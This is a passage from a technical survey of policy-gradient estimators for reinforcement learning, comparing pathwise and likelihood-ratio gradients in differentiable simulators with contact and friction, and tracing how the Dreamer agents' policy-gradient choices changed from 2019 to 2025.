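| Hopper | 3,941 ± 130 | 5,512 ± 286 | 5,067 ± 299 | 5,408 ± 4 | 5,526 ± 3 |
| Humanoid | 1,666 ± 411 | 7,508 ± 640 | 7,744 ± 859 | 8,603 ± 403 | 8,638 ± 422 |
| ANYmal | 8,245 ± 681 | 12,260 ± 3,650 | 14,569 ± 653 | 14,096 ± 82 | 15,674 ± 316 |
| Turning a cube | 37 ± 18 | 27 ± 21 | 175 ± 58 | 213 ± 34 | 238 ± 25 |

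RPO has the highest average on every task, but on the Ant and the humanoid its lead over SAPO is small compared with the spread. When Zhong and colleagues switched off the randomness in the finished policies, SAPO scored slightly higher on the Ant, 9,101 against 9,072. RPO's lead is clearer on the ANYmal and the cube.

RPO also learned faster. On the ANYmal, 10 million simulated steps took 80 minutes with RPO and 76 with SHAC, so RPO's additional updates added little time. SHAC had still not caught up after 40 million steps, which took more than five hours.

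Zhong and colleagues also tested RPO with parts of the method removed or changed. Limiting it to one update per backward pass slowed learning and lowered final performance. Removing the penalty also slowed learning, and removing the limit on the ratios hurt performance on the cube. When a much tighter limit replaced the penalty, training stayed unstable and the algorithm discarded most of the stored gradients early on.

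Reuse does not make the gradient less noisy. Each stored qₜ contains the same products of Jacobians as in SHAC, and if a stored value is far off, all five updates repeat the error. The method depends on short windows to keep such errors rare and on the two limits to reduce their effect.

### Gradient spread on a bouncing chain

The maximum window length depends on how quickly the gradients spread, and contact alone does not determine that. Shu and colleagues measured the spread on a chain of masses and springs that flies towards a wall in zero gravity. They differentiated the accumulated contact energy with respect to the launch velocity for an ensemble of launches that differed by about 10⁻⁶.

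With one wall, the chain bounced once and flew away, and the spread of the gradients stayed at its 40-step level for the rest of the simulation. With a second wall behind it, the chain bounced back and forth, and the spread grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps, doubling roughly every 200 steps.

At this slow rate, the spread grows by about 12 per cent over a 32-step window and fourfold over 400 steps. Keeping the same accuracy over 400 steps would require about 16 times as many samples, which is often feasible. Backpropagation through 400 steps might well work on this chain, although it failed completely on the Ant.

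Shu and colleagues say that they have not established chaos, because they did not measure a Lyapunov exponent. They also do not claim that the variance grows exponentially, that repeated contact is necessary for growth, or that a single contact can never cause it. Some of the same caution applies to the Ant, because Metz and colleagues observed exponential growth over rollouts of limited length and in only one of the two policies whose Jacobians they examined.

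For a new task, Shu and colleagues suggest comparing the variances of the pathwise and likelihood-ratio gradients at the intended horizon. They treat a larger pathwise variance as a warning, but not as proof that the likelihood-ratio estimator is better, since the two can also differ in bias and in computation per sample.

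## Contact and friction: when the pathwise gradient is biased as well as noisy

A pathwise gradient can be wrong on average even with an exact simulator, a short rollout and unlimited samples. This happens when a tiny change in an action makes the outcome jump, as when a ball that would have cleared a wall hits it instead. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) worked out when such jumps bias the pathwise gradient and how this bias differs from ordinary noise in the estimate. They add Gaussian noise to every action, so the average outcome has a derivative everywhere even if single outcomes jump. The pathwise and likelihood-ratio gradients are both meant to estimate that derivative.

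### A jump that the derivatives miss

The simplest case has one action and one step. Suppose a throw earns a reward of 1 if it clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't. Let x be the amount by which the throw exceeds the speed it needs. The reward is then the step function u(x), which is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x < 0. The policy aims for x = θ, and normal noise w with standard deviation σ turns this into x = θ + w. The average reward J is the probability of clearing the wall. It rises smoothly with θ, and its slope is

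dJ/dθ = (1/(√(2π)σ)) exp(−θ²/(2σ²))

For θ = 0 and σ = 1, the slope is 0.40. The pathwise estimate averages the derivatives of u at the sampled points, which are all zero because u is flat on both sides of the jump and no sample lands exactly on it. The estimate and the sample variance are therefore exactly zero for any number of samples. A likelihood-ratio sample, u(θ + w)w/σ², has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average of a thousand samples has a standard error of about 0.02.

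The missing part has a simple formula. Suppose f jumps by an amount Δ at the point c and is smooth elsewhere, and let p be the density of the noise. Writing the average as an integral of f(x)p(x − θ) and integrating by parts on each side of the jump gives

d/dθ E[f(θ + w)] = E[f′(θ + w)] + Δ·p(c − θ)

The pathwise gradient estimates only the first term. The second is the height of the jump times the density of outcomes at the jump, and no derivative of f contains it. A sampling method can't recover this term by treating the derivative of the step function as an infinite spike, as physicists often do. The spike restores the term in an integral, but the samples miss the spike.

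Suh and colleagues prove that the pathwise gradient is unbiased if the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps, and the cost has a continuous derivative. The dynamics can still have kinks, as when a contact force starts at zero and grows as two bodies press together. The likelihood-ratio gradient is unbiased even if both the dynamics and the cost have jumps, as long as neither grows faster than a polynomial and the policy is smooth.

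The outcome can vary smoothly even when there is contact. A ball that bounces off a flat floor slightly earlier usually ends up in a slightly different place. But the outcome can jump when the sequence of contacts changes. Shu and colleagues point to an early example from 2000, when Popović and colleagues simulated a particle bouncing off an obstacle with flat faces and plotted the outcome against the simulation's parameters. The plot was smooth except for jumps where the impact switched from one face to another.

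In two small tasks, the bias from the missing term changed where the optimiser ended up as well as how fast it got there. The first task is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall that stops it on impact. Gradient descent with pathwise gradients got stuck in a region where the cost is flat. With the likelihood-ratio gradient, it found the best throw because some of the noisy samples cleared the wall. In the second task, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the pathwise gradient increased the transfer until the ball missed the bar, and the optimiser could not recover. With the likelihood-ratio gradient, the optimiser stopped at a safe distance from the edge.

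### Empirical bias

Many simulators replace each jump with a steep but continuous transition, which makes the pathwise gradient unbiased in theory. Suh and colleagues show that this may not help with a realistic number of samples.

A random variable z that equals 1/β with probability β and 0 otherwise has mean 1 for every β and variance 1/β − 1. With β = 0.001, a batch of 100 samples contains only zeros about 90 per cent of the time. The estimated mean and the sample variance are then both 0, so the batch looks perfectly reliable. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. Their definition requires an event with probability at least 1 − β under which all samples lie within S of their average, but that average differs from the true mean by at least Δ. Here the event is z = 0, with Δ = 1 and S = 0.

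They also prove that for small β, the true variance is at least about Δ²/β. Empirical bias is therefore a form of high variance that doesn't show up in most batches.

Friction produces this pattern. In the Coulomb model, the friction force opposes sliding with a fixed strength, so it flips when the sliding direction changes. Simulators usually replace the flip with a ramp over a narrow range of velocities. If the ramp is scaled to rise from 0 to 1 over a width ν, its slope is 1/ν. With normal noise in the velocity, centred on the middle of the ramp with σ = 1, a sample lands on the ramp with probability of about 0.4ν and otherwise has a derivative of zero. The true slope is 0.40, as for the step function.

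For ν = 0.001, only one sample in 2,500 lands on the ramp, where the derivative is 1,000. About 96 per cent of batches of 100 samples therefore give a gradient of 0, and nearly all the rest give 10, which is 25 times too large. Narrowing the ramp makes the friction more realistic, but each halving of ν doubles the true variance and leaves even more batches with a sample variance of zero. At ν = 0, the ramp becomes a step function, the true variance is zero, and the bias no longer depends on the number of samples.

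Sharp corners behave the same way. When Suh and colleagues put a rounded dome on top of the wall, the ball's landing point became a continuous function of the throw, but a very steep one for the few balls that hit the dome.

This is a problem for inverse-variance weighting, which total propagation relies on. If all the pathwise samples are zero, their sample variance is also zero, so the likelihood-ratio gradient gets zero weight even though it is the only estimate that contains the slope.

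### Noise from stiffness and from chaos

Pathwise gradients can also have noise that does show up in the sample variance. One cause is stiffness that lasts as long as two bodies touch. Suppose a simulator models contact as a spring whose force is k times the overlap. In one time step h, a body of mass m then changes its velocity by hk/m for each unit of overlap. With m = 1 and h = 0.01, this derivative is 0.1 for k = 10 and 10 for k = 1,000. Every rollout in which the bodies touch contains these derivatives, so an ordinary batch shows how large they are.

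Suh and colleagues measured this on two blocks on a line, one pushing the other. As they increased the spring stiffness k, the variance of the pathwise gradient rose above that of the likelihood-ratio gradient. Eventually the spring was too stiff for the time step, and the simulation became unstable. A smaller time step can help, but it takes more computation.

Chaos can arise without stiffness or contact, as it does in the logistic map. Suh and colleagues showed this with a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end that swing freely. They took the gradient, with respect to the pendulum's initial position, of the squared distance between its final position and a target. Once the rollouts were long enough, the likelihood-ratio gradient had lower variance than the pathwise gradient.

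The likelihood-ratio gradient is immune to both effects because its variance does not depend on the derivatives of the dynamics. If the total cost is at most B_V in absolute value and the policy's derivative with respect to its parameters has norm at most B_π, then with N rollouts

variance ≤ (B_V² B_π² / N) · Hn/σ²

where H is the horizon, n is the number of action coordinates that receive noise and σ is the standard deviation of that noise. The proof is short. Each rollout contributes its total cost, divided by σ², times a sum over steps of the noise multiplied by the policy's derivative. The noise at different steps is independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish when one squares the sum. What remains is H terms of at most B_π²nσ² each, and multiplying by B_V²/σ⁴ gives the bound.

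The bound can still be large. With B_V = B_π = 1, one action coordinate, 200 steps and σ = 0.1, it is 20,000/N, and halving σ quadruples it. If the cost at each step can be as high as 1, B_V grows in proportion to the horizon H and the bound grows as H³, so going from 200 to 400 steps multiplies it by 8. If the standard deviation of the pathwise gradient grows by 5 per cent per step, the same 200 extra steps multiply its variance by about 3 × 10⁸.

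### Changing the contact model

Some of these problems depend on how the simulator handles contact. Suh and colleagues note that some simulators solve for the contact forces over a whole time step instead of computing them from a stiff spring. This reduces the problems caused by stiffness, but jumps caused by the shapes of objects remain. Another option is to start with soft contact and gradually make it more realistic during training. However, the policy trains in a different physical system while the contact is soft, and the derivatives become large again late in training.

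Softer contact can also provide a gradient where there would otherwise be none. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that if the reward depends only on how an object moves, a robot that hasn't touched the object gets no signal to approach it. In Shu and colleagues' experiment with a bouncing chain of masses and springs, the derivative of the contact energy with respect to launch speed was also zero at five of the 60 speeds they tried, because the chain didn't reach the wall in time.

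A compromise is to simulate hard contact and relax it only when computing derivatives, as the robot simulator Dojo can do. The states then stay realistic, but Shu and colleagues warn that the resulting direction may not be the gradient of the simulated objective, or of any objective. The usual guarantees for gradient descent therefore don't apply without further conditions.

### A mixed gradient with a limit on its error

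Suh and colleagues left the simulator as it was and changed the estimator. Their alpha-order batched gradient, or AoBG, mixes the average pathwise gradient g₁ and the average likelihood-ratio gradient g₀, computed from separate rollouts:

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀,  with α between 0 and 1

Inverse-variance weighting would choose α from the sample variances alone. AoBG adds a condition that limits how far the mixture may be from the true gradient. Let B = ‖g₁ − g₀‖ be the distance between the two estimates, and let ε be a bound on the error of g₀ that holds with high probability. Since g differs from g₀ by αB, its own error is at most ε + αB. AoBG minimises the estimated variance subject to

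ε + αB ≤ γ

where the user chooses the tolerance γ. If the inverse-variance weight satisfies the condition, AoBG uses it. Otherwise it sets α = (γ − ε)/B. If ε is already larger than γ, there are too few samples to guarantee the requested accuracy, and AoBG uses only the likelihood-ratio gradient.

For the step function with θ = 0, σ = 1 and a thousand samples, g₁ is 0 with no sample variance and g₀ is about 0.40. Inverse-variance weighting therefore sets α = 1 and returns 0. If ε is 0.06, about three standard errors, and γ is 0.10, AoBG sets α = (0.10 − 0.06)/0.40 = 0.1 and returns 0.36. If γ is above 0.46, the condition no longer limits α and the result is again 0.

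The guarantee depends on the accuracy of ε, which Suh and colleagues compute from a standard concentration inequality. The inequality requires a limit on how far any single sample can be from the mean. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so they use an educated guess, which they acknowledge is not fully rigorous. The mixture also keeps a fraction α of the pathwise gradient's bias. The tutorial on contact models describes an alternative that adds a correction, estimated from returns alone, to the pathwise gradient. Under its assumptions, this estimator is unbiased for the objective averaged over Gaussian noise, even if the user doesn't know where the jumps are.

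### Pushing, friction and tennis

Suh and colleagues compared the three gradients on tasks that separate the causes of failure. They first checked the simulator's derivatives against likelihood-ratio estimates on a one-step cost, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the results.

In the pushing task, the optimiser had to find 200 forces on the first block that would bring the second to a target. The pathwise gradient did better than the likelihood-ratio gradient with a soft contact spring (k = 10), but worse with a stiff one (k = 1,000). AoBG moved towards the better gradient in each case.

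In the friction task, a force on one body has to move another through the friction between them. The pathwise gradient made the fastest progress at first, but it omitted the jump in cost when one body slides off the other, and performance fell sharply within a few iterations. The likelihood-ratio gradient and AoBG both solved the task, AoBG slightly faster.

The tennis task trained a policy, a linear feedback rule with 21 parameters, to move a paddle so that it bounced balls from different starting positions to a target over 200 steps. The simulator computed the exact moment of each impact, so its derivatives were correct for every ball the paddle hit. The remaining difficulty was the jump between a hit and a miss. The policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls, while those trained with the likelihood-ratio gradient and AoBG learned to return them. Of these two, AoBG again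 converged slightly faster.

These tasks show that bias can decide the outcome of training, but not how often it does in practice, because Suh and colleagues chose them for their jumps or stiff contact. In the two tasks with jumps, AoBG had only a small advantage over the plain likelihood-ratio gradient, and each pathwise sample takes more computation because it needs a backward pass.

### A test that needs no task-specific threshold

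*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas, Yaguchi and Matsuo, 2026) repeated these experiments with the original code and confirmed that empirical bias occurs. Near the wall, inverse-variance weighting gave the pathwise gradient too much weight even with 1,000 samples, and on the friction and tennis tasks it stalled along with the pathwise gradient.

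They also found that AoBG depends heavily on its tolerance γ. The values they used ranged from 0.005 to 10⁸:

| Task | Samples per gradient | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and wall, measuring the gradient error | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Ball and wall, optimising the throw | 50 | 0.014 |
| Ball and pivoting bar | 50 | 0.2 |
| Tennis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pushing, soft spring | 100 | 1,000 |
| Friction | 100 | 30,000 |
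| Pushing, stiff spring | 10 | 10⁸ |

Part of this range comes from units, because the tolerance γ is an absolute error in the gradient. If the cost is multiplied by 1,000, γ must be too. But the best value also depends on the number of samples. With three samples on the soft pushing task, γ had to be above roughly 50,000 for good performance. At the setting in the table, AoBG fell back on the likelihood-ratio gradient, although the task is smooth and the pathwise gradient was far better.

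Their alternative, the discontinuity detection composite gradient (DDCG), checks whether the pathwise gradients vary as much as the function values suggest they should. Suppose f is a quadratic function with average gradient ḡ and the same curvature L in all D input dimensions, and each input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then

Var[f] = σ²‖ḡ‖² + ½DL²σ⁴,  Var[∇f] = DL²σ²

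Eliminating L gives Var[∇f] = 2Var[f]/σ² − 2‖ḡ‖². If the function values vary a lot while the gradients hardly vary, something other than the visible slopes must be moving the function, such as a jump. DDCG therefore tests whether

v̂ + ε_v ≥ 2(1 − c) Var[f]/σ² − 2‖ḡ‖²

where v̂ is the sample variance of the gradients, ε_v allows for sampling error and c allows for functions that are not quite quadratic. If the inequality holds, DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting. If it fails, DDCG uses only the likelihood-ratio gradient.

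For the step function with θ = 0 and σ = 1, the variance of the function values is 0.25. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.35, while the gradients and their sample variance are zero, so the test fails, as it should. The test also works at any scale, because multiplying the cost by a constant multiplies both sides by the same factor.

Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 for every task. DDCG matched or beat AoBG throughout and kept working with as few as three to ten samples, where AoBG often needed a new tolerance. On the pushing, friction and tennis tasks, any c from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results. The choice of c matters more for small jumps. In the ball-and-wall task, it determines whether DDCG detects a second, milder jump.

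Part of DDCG's advantage is that its test only has to estimate variances, while AoBG needs an accurate likelihood-ratio gradient, which becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. In a linear example with 128 dimensions, AoBG's statistic needed about 65 times as many samples as DDCG's for the same relative precision. This doesn't imply a similar difference in the quality of the final gradients.

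Onoda and colleagues expected stiff pushing to produce bias, but both AoBG and DDCG produced weights close to plain inverse-variance weighting. The team concluded that stiffness had caused visible noise instead, which fits the spring example above.

### Whether bias matters on standard robots

In the second half of the study, Onoda and colleagues tested whether bias also limits training on common benchmarks. They used CartPole, the one-legged Hopper and the Ant in a simulator that models contact with springs. They made the springs 10 times stiffer for the Ant and 50 times stiffer for the Hopper to make bias more likely to appear. The main method was IVW-H, which applies inverse-variance weighting separately for each time step and action coordinate.

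IVW-H measures the variances across the robots that the simulator runs in parallel, so it needs no extra simulation. Unlike total propagation, it mixes the two gradients only after computing both for every action. Onoda and colleagues expect a full version of total propagation to work better, but they find it awkward to build into existing simulators.

On CartPole, every method except the likelihood-ratio gradient reached a similar reward. On the stiffened Ant, IVW-H did best, followed by ordinary inverse-variance weighting, AoBG and GI-PPO, while both pure gradients performed poorly. On the stiffened Hopper, the likelihood-ratio gradient beat the pathwise gradient, and GI-PPO failed to learn. Inverse-variance weighting and AoBG did well there, and IVW-H did better than both. With the original contact settings, the gap between IVW-H and ordinary inverse-variance weighting was small or absent.

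IVW-H contains no test for discontinuities. Onoda and colleagues also tried AoBG with tolerances from 10 to 10⁶ on the two robots with contact, and it never beat inverse-variance weighting. They argue that some tolerance should have helped if bias were the main obstacle, and conclude that variance matters more than bias on these tasks.

The results support the narrower conclusion that one can train these robots well without a separate check for bias. AoBG's failure to help is weak evidence that bias was absent, since the same study had shown that AoBG's check is unreliable when likelihood-ratio gradients are noisy. DDCG would have been a better test, but Onoda and colleagues chose not to apply it here. Inverse-variance weighting can also reduce bias without detecting it, because it shifts weight to the unbiased likelihood-ratio gradient whenever a batch contains some of the very large derivatives.

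Only two of the three tasks involve contact, and both reward running. Landing a foot slightly early probably changes the robot's speed only a little, whereas missing the ball with a paddle loses the whole reward. The contact forces in this simulator are also continuous, so they cannot produce the strict bias that a step function does. Bias determined the outcome in the friction and tennis tasks, and it could also do so in tasks such as catching, throwing or grasping.

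Parmas, who had introduced the variance account in *PIPPS*, also supplied the idea and most of the mathematics for this study. That connection is relevant but doesn't invalidate the experiments, and the study also confirms bias in the tasks of Suh and colleagues. Shu and colleagues accept that controlling variance mattered more on these benchmarks, but point out that this doesn't show that chaos was the cause or settle the question for robotics in general.

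*∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) provides independent evidence from a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, trained with exact derivatives of a physics engine to imitate recorded human movements. Some of these derivatives can grow without bound. For example, when the robot's feet nearly touch, the direction of the contact force becomes extremely sensitive to their position. In a few training windows, the gradient grew by a factor of up to 4.9 × 10²¹.

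They clipped each rollout's gradient relative to the median of the batch, at every step of the backward pass. Training diverged or stalled without clipping, but with it the policy reached a normalised score of 0.929 in 78 minutes, compared with 0.721 for PPO after six hours. Such clipping would fail in the friction example, where the median gradient is zero and the entire slope comes from rare large samples. The humanoid learned well with its largest gradients clipped, so those samples probably carried little useful information.

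This agrees with Onoda and colleagues' reading, on a harder task and with a different simulator. But Lu and Chen did not measure the bias that jumps cause. They call exact gradients unbiased in the sense that they are derivatives of the simulated system rather than of a learned copy. Imitation also provides a detailed reward at every step, which usually guides the policy towards the recorded movement, so a single missed contact rarely determines the result.

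## The Dreamer agents: from pathwise to likelihood-ratio gradients

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and co-authors have developed since 2019. Each agent learns a world model from images and trains its policy on rollouts inside that model. The first agent backpropagated through those rollouts, but Dreamer 4 (2025) does not. The Dreamer papers give reasons other than exploding gradients for some of the changes, and no reason for one of them, so the shift is not clear evidence that exploding gradients made the method unworkable.

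The table shows how each agent estimates the policy gradient. Straight-through gradients are an approximate form of the pathwise gradient for discrete choices.

| Agent | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Straight-through | Pathwise |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Likelihood ratio | Pathwise |
| DreamerV3, first version (2023) | Likelihood ratio | Pathwise |
| DreamerV3, revised version | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
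| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Likelihood ratio, using only the sign of the advantage | None |

### Rollouts in a latent space

An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, most of which hardly matter for control. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, therefore make their predictions in a latent space, a compact description of the situation that the model learns for itself. The model has four parts:

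- an encoder, which computes the latent state from the previous state, the last action and the new image
- a transition model, which predicts the latent state without seeing the image
- a reward model
- a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the latent state

Training improves the reconstructions and reward predictions, and brings the encoder's and transition model's distributions closer together. The transition model can then run on its own. It doesn't need to produce images, so thousands of rollouts fit on one GPU. Hafner and colleagues call learning from these rollouts latent imagination.

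The random part of the latent state is Gaussian, with 30 dimensions, so the model can compute it as a mean plus a standard deviation times noise. The policy chooses actions in the same way:

a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ε)

where tanh keeps the action within its limits. With the noise held fixed, the whole rollout is differentiable. For each update, the agent takes 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and starts a 15-step rollout from every recorded state, 2,500 in all. The model stays fixed while the policy and critic learn.

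### The λ-return

The critic-closed objective described earlier needs a depth at which the critic takes over. The λ-return averages over many depths instead. Let Vⁿ be the estimate that uses n imagined rewards and then the critic v:

Vⁿ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₙ)

The λ-return for a rollout of H steps is

V^λ = (1 − λ) Σ λⁿ⁻¹Vⁿ + λᴴ⁻¹Vᴴ,  with n running from 1 to H − 1

Dreamer uses λ = 0.95 and H = 15, so the one-step estimate gets 5 per cent of the weight, the 2- to 14-step estimates get progressively less, and the full 15-step estimate gets the remaining 49 per cent. The critic learns to predict the λ-return, and the policy learns to maximise its sum over all the states in the rollout.

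Hafner and colleagues present λ as a way to balance bias and variance, but it also reduces the weight of long products of Jacobians, because a reward k steps ahead counts λᵏ times its discounted value. In the linear system whose Jacobians are all 1.2, the product that links the first action to the last of 15 states is about 12.8. Weighting by λ¹⁴ and γ¹⁵, with γ = 0.99, reduces it to about 5.4. The weighted product still grows with depth if the unweighted product grows by more than about 6 per cent per step.

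### Results of the first Dreamer

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks, using only images as input, with a maximum score of 1,000. It averaged 823 after 5 million simulated steps. D4PG, a strong method that uses no model, averaged 786 after 100 million. PlaNet, which uses the same kind of world model but plans its actions online instead of training a policy, averaged 332 after 5 million. Dreamer took about 3 hours per million steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

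*Dream to Control*, which introduced the first Dreamer agent, used pathwise gradients because a neural-network model already provides derivatives of multi-step returns, and it presented these as an efficient way to train a policy. It noted that earlier work had often avoided such derivatives for robustness to model errors, and cited *PIPPS* as an example. It reported no comparison with the same agent trained using a likelihood-ratio gradient.

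"Dream to Control" compares Dreamer with PlaNet and a version of Dreamer without a critic at several rollout lengths. Dreamer depended least on the length and did well even with short rollouts. The version without a critic became short-sighted. It could learn to walk, where quick reactions are enough, but not tasks such as the hopper, where the reward for an action comes much later. With 20-step rollouts, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 tasks and tied on 4.

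This comparison shows the value of the critic but gives little evidence about gradient noise, because all the Dreamer runs used the same estimator. The rollouts were also short. Each action lasted two simulator steps, so 15 imagined steps covered 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Parmas, Seno and Aoki later found, when they introduced Total Propagation X, that Dreamer can fail with longer rollouts. The original agent clipped gradients with a norm above 100, but its paper does not report how often it did so.

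### Discrete states in DreamerV2

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) turned to Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of joystick and button actions. They also replaced the Gaussian part of the latent state with 32 categorical variables, each taking one of 32 values. Written as zeros and ones, these variables form a vector of 1,024 entries, 32 of which are 1.

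This discrete state did better than a Gaussian one on 42 of 55 games and worse on 8. Hafner and colleagues say they do not know why, but one of their hypotheses is that discrete variables suit abrupt events, such as an enemy disappearing or the player entering a new room.

A discrete sample has no useful derivative, since a small change in a probability usually leaves the sampled value the same and occasionally makes it jump. Straight-through gradients avoid this by pretending that the sample is the probability itself. If z is the sample and p its probability, the program computes

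z + p − stop(p)

where stop tells it to treat its argument as a constant. On the forward pass, p and stop(p) cancel and the model receives z. On the backward pass, only p has a derivative, so the gradient that arrives at the sample passes unchanged to the probability.

The straight-through gradient is biased. Suppose z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the return is z². The average return is p, so its true derivative with respect to p is 1. The straight-through estimate is 2z, which averages 2p, or 0.2 at p = 0.1 and 1.8 at p = 0.9. The estimate is exact if the return is a linear function of z, but the rest of a rollout through a neural network is far from linear. Backpropagation with straight-through gradients still multiplies Jacobians over time, so the gradients can also explode.

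The likelihood-ratio gradient does not have either problem. DreamerV2 can mix it with the straight-through gradient, using a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Leaving out a bonus for randomness, the policy maximises the sum over the rollout of

ρ ln π(aₜ | zₜ) · stop(V^λₜ − v(zₜ)) + (1 − ρ)V^λₜ

where zₜ now stands for the full latent state. The first term gives the likelihood-ratio gradient with the critic as its baseline. The second gives the gradient from backpropagation through the model. Hafner and colleagues expected the second to learn faster at first, because it has low variance, and the first to reach a better policy in the end, because it is unbiased.

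### Why Atari and continuous control got different estimators

Using a slightly earlier version of the agent, they removed each part of the mixture in turn and compared the results with the full mixture on the 55 games. They counted differences of less than 5 per cent as ties.

| Gradient used | Better than the mixture | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Straight-through only | 5 | 44 | 6 |

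Without the likelihood-ratio gradient, the median score fell from 1.64 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional player, so most of the agent's score depended on that gradient. The mixture scored slightly higher than the likelihood ratio alone, and much higher on two games, James Bond and Seaquest. But in their list of changes, Hafner and colleagues say that mixing brought little or no benefit, and they set ρ to 1 for the final Atari agent. With this setting, DreamerV2 had a median score of 2.15, compared with 1.47 for Rainbow, the better of two leading model-free agents by this measure.

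"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" reports the opposite for continuous control. Backpropagation through the model worked "substantially better" there, so ρ was set to 0. The agent learned to make a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions stand up and walk from images alone. The paper gives no scores for the likelihood-ratio gradient on this task, so the size of the difference is unknown. It describes replacing the categorical actions with continuous ones but doesn't mention returning to a Gaussian latent state. If the latent state was still discrete, straight-through gradients worked well on this task too, at least over 15 steps.

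To explain the Atari result, they conjecture that straight-through gradients alone are unsuitable for training a policy because they are biased. *TransDreamer* (2022), which replaces Dreamer's recurrent model with a transformer, gives this bias as the reason DreamerV2 uses a likelihood-ratio gradient. The ablation measured game scores and not the gradients themselves, so it does not show whether bias or variance was responsible.

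The DreamerV2 paper mentions exploding gradients only in a hypothesis about the discrete latent state. Straight-through gradients leave out a term that would scale the gradient, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that this might reduce both exploding and vanishing gradients. If so, switching to a discrete state would have made backpropagation through the model more stable.

### The two versions of DreamerV3

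DreamerV3 is best known as the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum. It was designed mainly to work on many kinds of task with the same settings. The first version of its preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), followed DreamerV2 in using backpropagation through the model for continuous actions and the likelihood ratio for discrete ones.

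The revised version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* uses the likelihood ratio for both. Each action's log-probability gets the weight

(V^λ − v(s)) / max(1, S)

where S is the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Dividing by S keeps the gradient and the bonus for randomness in proportion when one task has much larger returns than another. The limit of 1 prevents the agent from magnifying noise when returns are small.

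Hafner and colleagues give no reason for the switch and do not list it among the changes from earlier Dreamers. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) presented the agent in *Nature* in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The paper's abstract matches that of the revised preprint almost word for word, which suggests that the published agent also uses the likelihood ratio for continuous actions.

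The switch did not obviously hurt performance. Both versions of the preprint report the best results to date on 18 control tasks with direct measurements as input and on 20 with images as input. However, the network architecture also changed between the versions, and neither version compares the two estimators on continuous actions.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaced the recurrent model with a transformer. The model has 2 billion parameters, of which 1.6 billion predict the dynamics. It generates each frame in four passes that gradually turn noise into a latent description of the image.

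Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. It learned to predict the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and then improved its policy on imagined rollouts. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A version that only imitated the players did worse, and training on imagined rollouts helped most with the hardest items.

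In the last stage of training, the transformer is frozen. Only two small networks on top of it learn, one for the policy and one for the critic. The policy update uses a method called PMPO. It computes the advantage of each imagined step, which is the λ-return minus the critic's estimate, and sorts the steps into a set D⁺ with positive or zero advantages and a set D⁻ with negative ones. It then minimises

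½ · mean of ln π(a | s) over D⁻ − ½ · mean of ln π(a | s) over D⁺ + 0.3 · KL

This makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. The KL term keeps the policy close to the behaviour of human players by penalising how far it moves from its imitation of them.

No gradient passes through the model. The transformer generates the rollout, the critic and the reward network score it, and the update differentiates only the log-probabilities of actions and the KL term. The update resembles a likelihood-ratio gradient, but it uses only the sign of the advantage, so an action with an advantage of 0.01 gets the same weight as one with an advantage of 100. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the average return.

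Hafner and colleagues give two reasons for using PMPO: it removes the need to normalise returns, and it gives equal attention to tasks with different reward scales, which matters because the agent learns 20 Minecraft tasks at once. They compare it with the earlier Dreamers' policy updates but do not discuss backpropagating the return through the new model. They report that training the whole transformer in the last stage brings small additional benefits but requires more computation. That would update the model's weights but still not differentiate the return along the rollout.

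### Did exploding gradients cause the change?

The stated reasons for these changes do not include gradient explosion. Exploding gradients may still have been a reason, since researchers often drop a method that works badly without writing about it. But each change also has a simpler possible explanation.

Discrete actions can explain the switch to likelihood-ratio gradients on Atari. Pathwise gradients need an approximation when actions are discrete, while likelihood-ratio gradients do not, and the likelihood ratio performed much better in the ablation. The first Dreamer had already backpropagated through discrete actions on some Atari games using straight-through gradients, but this approach worked less well on the full set of 55. Discrete actions can also explain the choice in Dreamer 4, whose policy chooses from 121 mouse movements and 23 on-off settings for keys. They cannot explain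 the change in the revised DreamerV3, which affected continuous actions.

The most likely motive for that change is to use a single estimator for all tasks. DreamerV2 needed different values of ρ for games and for robots, and the revised DreamerV3 paper removes this setting and presents one configuration for more than 150 tasks. However, the first version of DreamerV3 also claimed fixed settings for all domains, even though it chose the estimator by the type of action. A single estimator therefore simplifies the algorithm but was not necessary for that claim.

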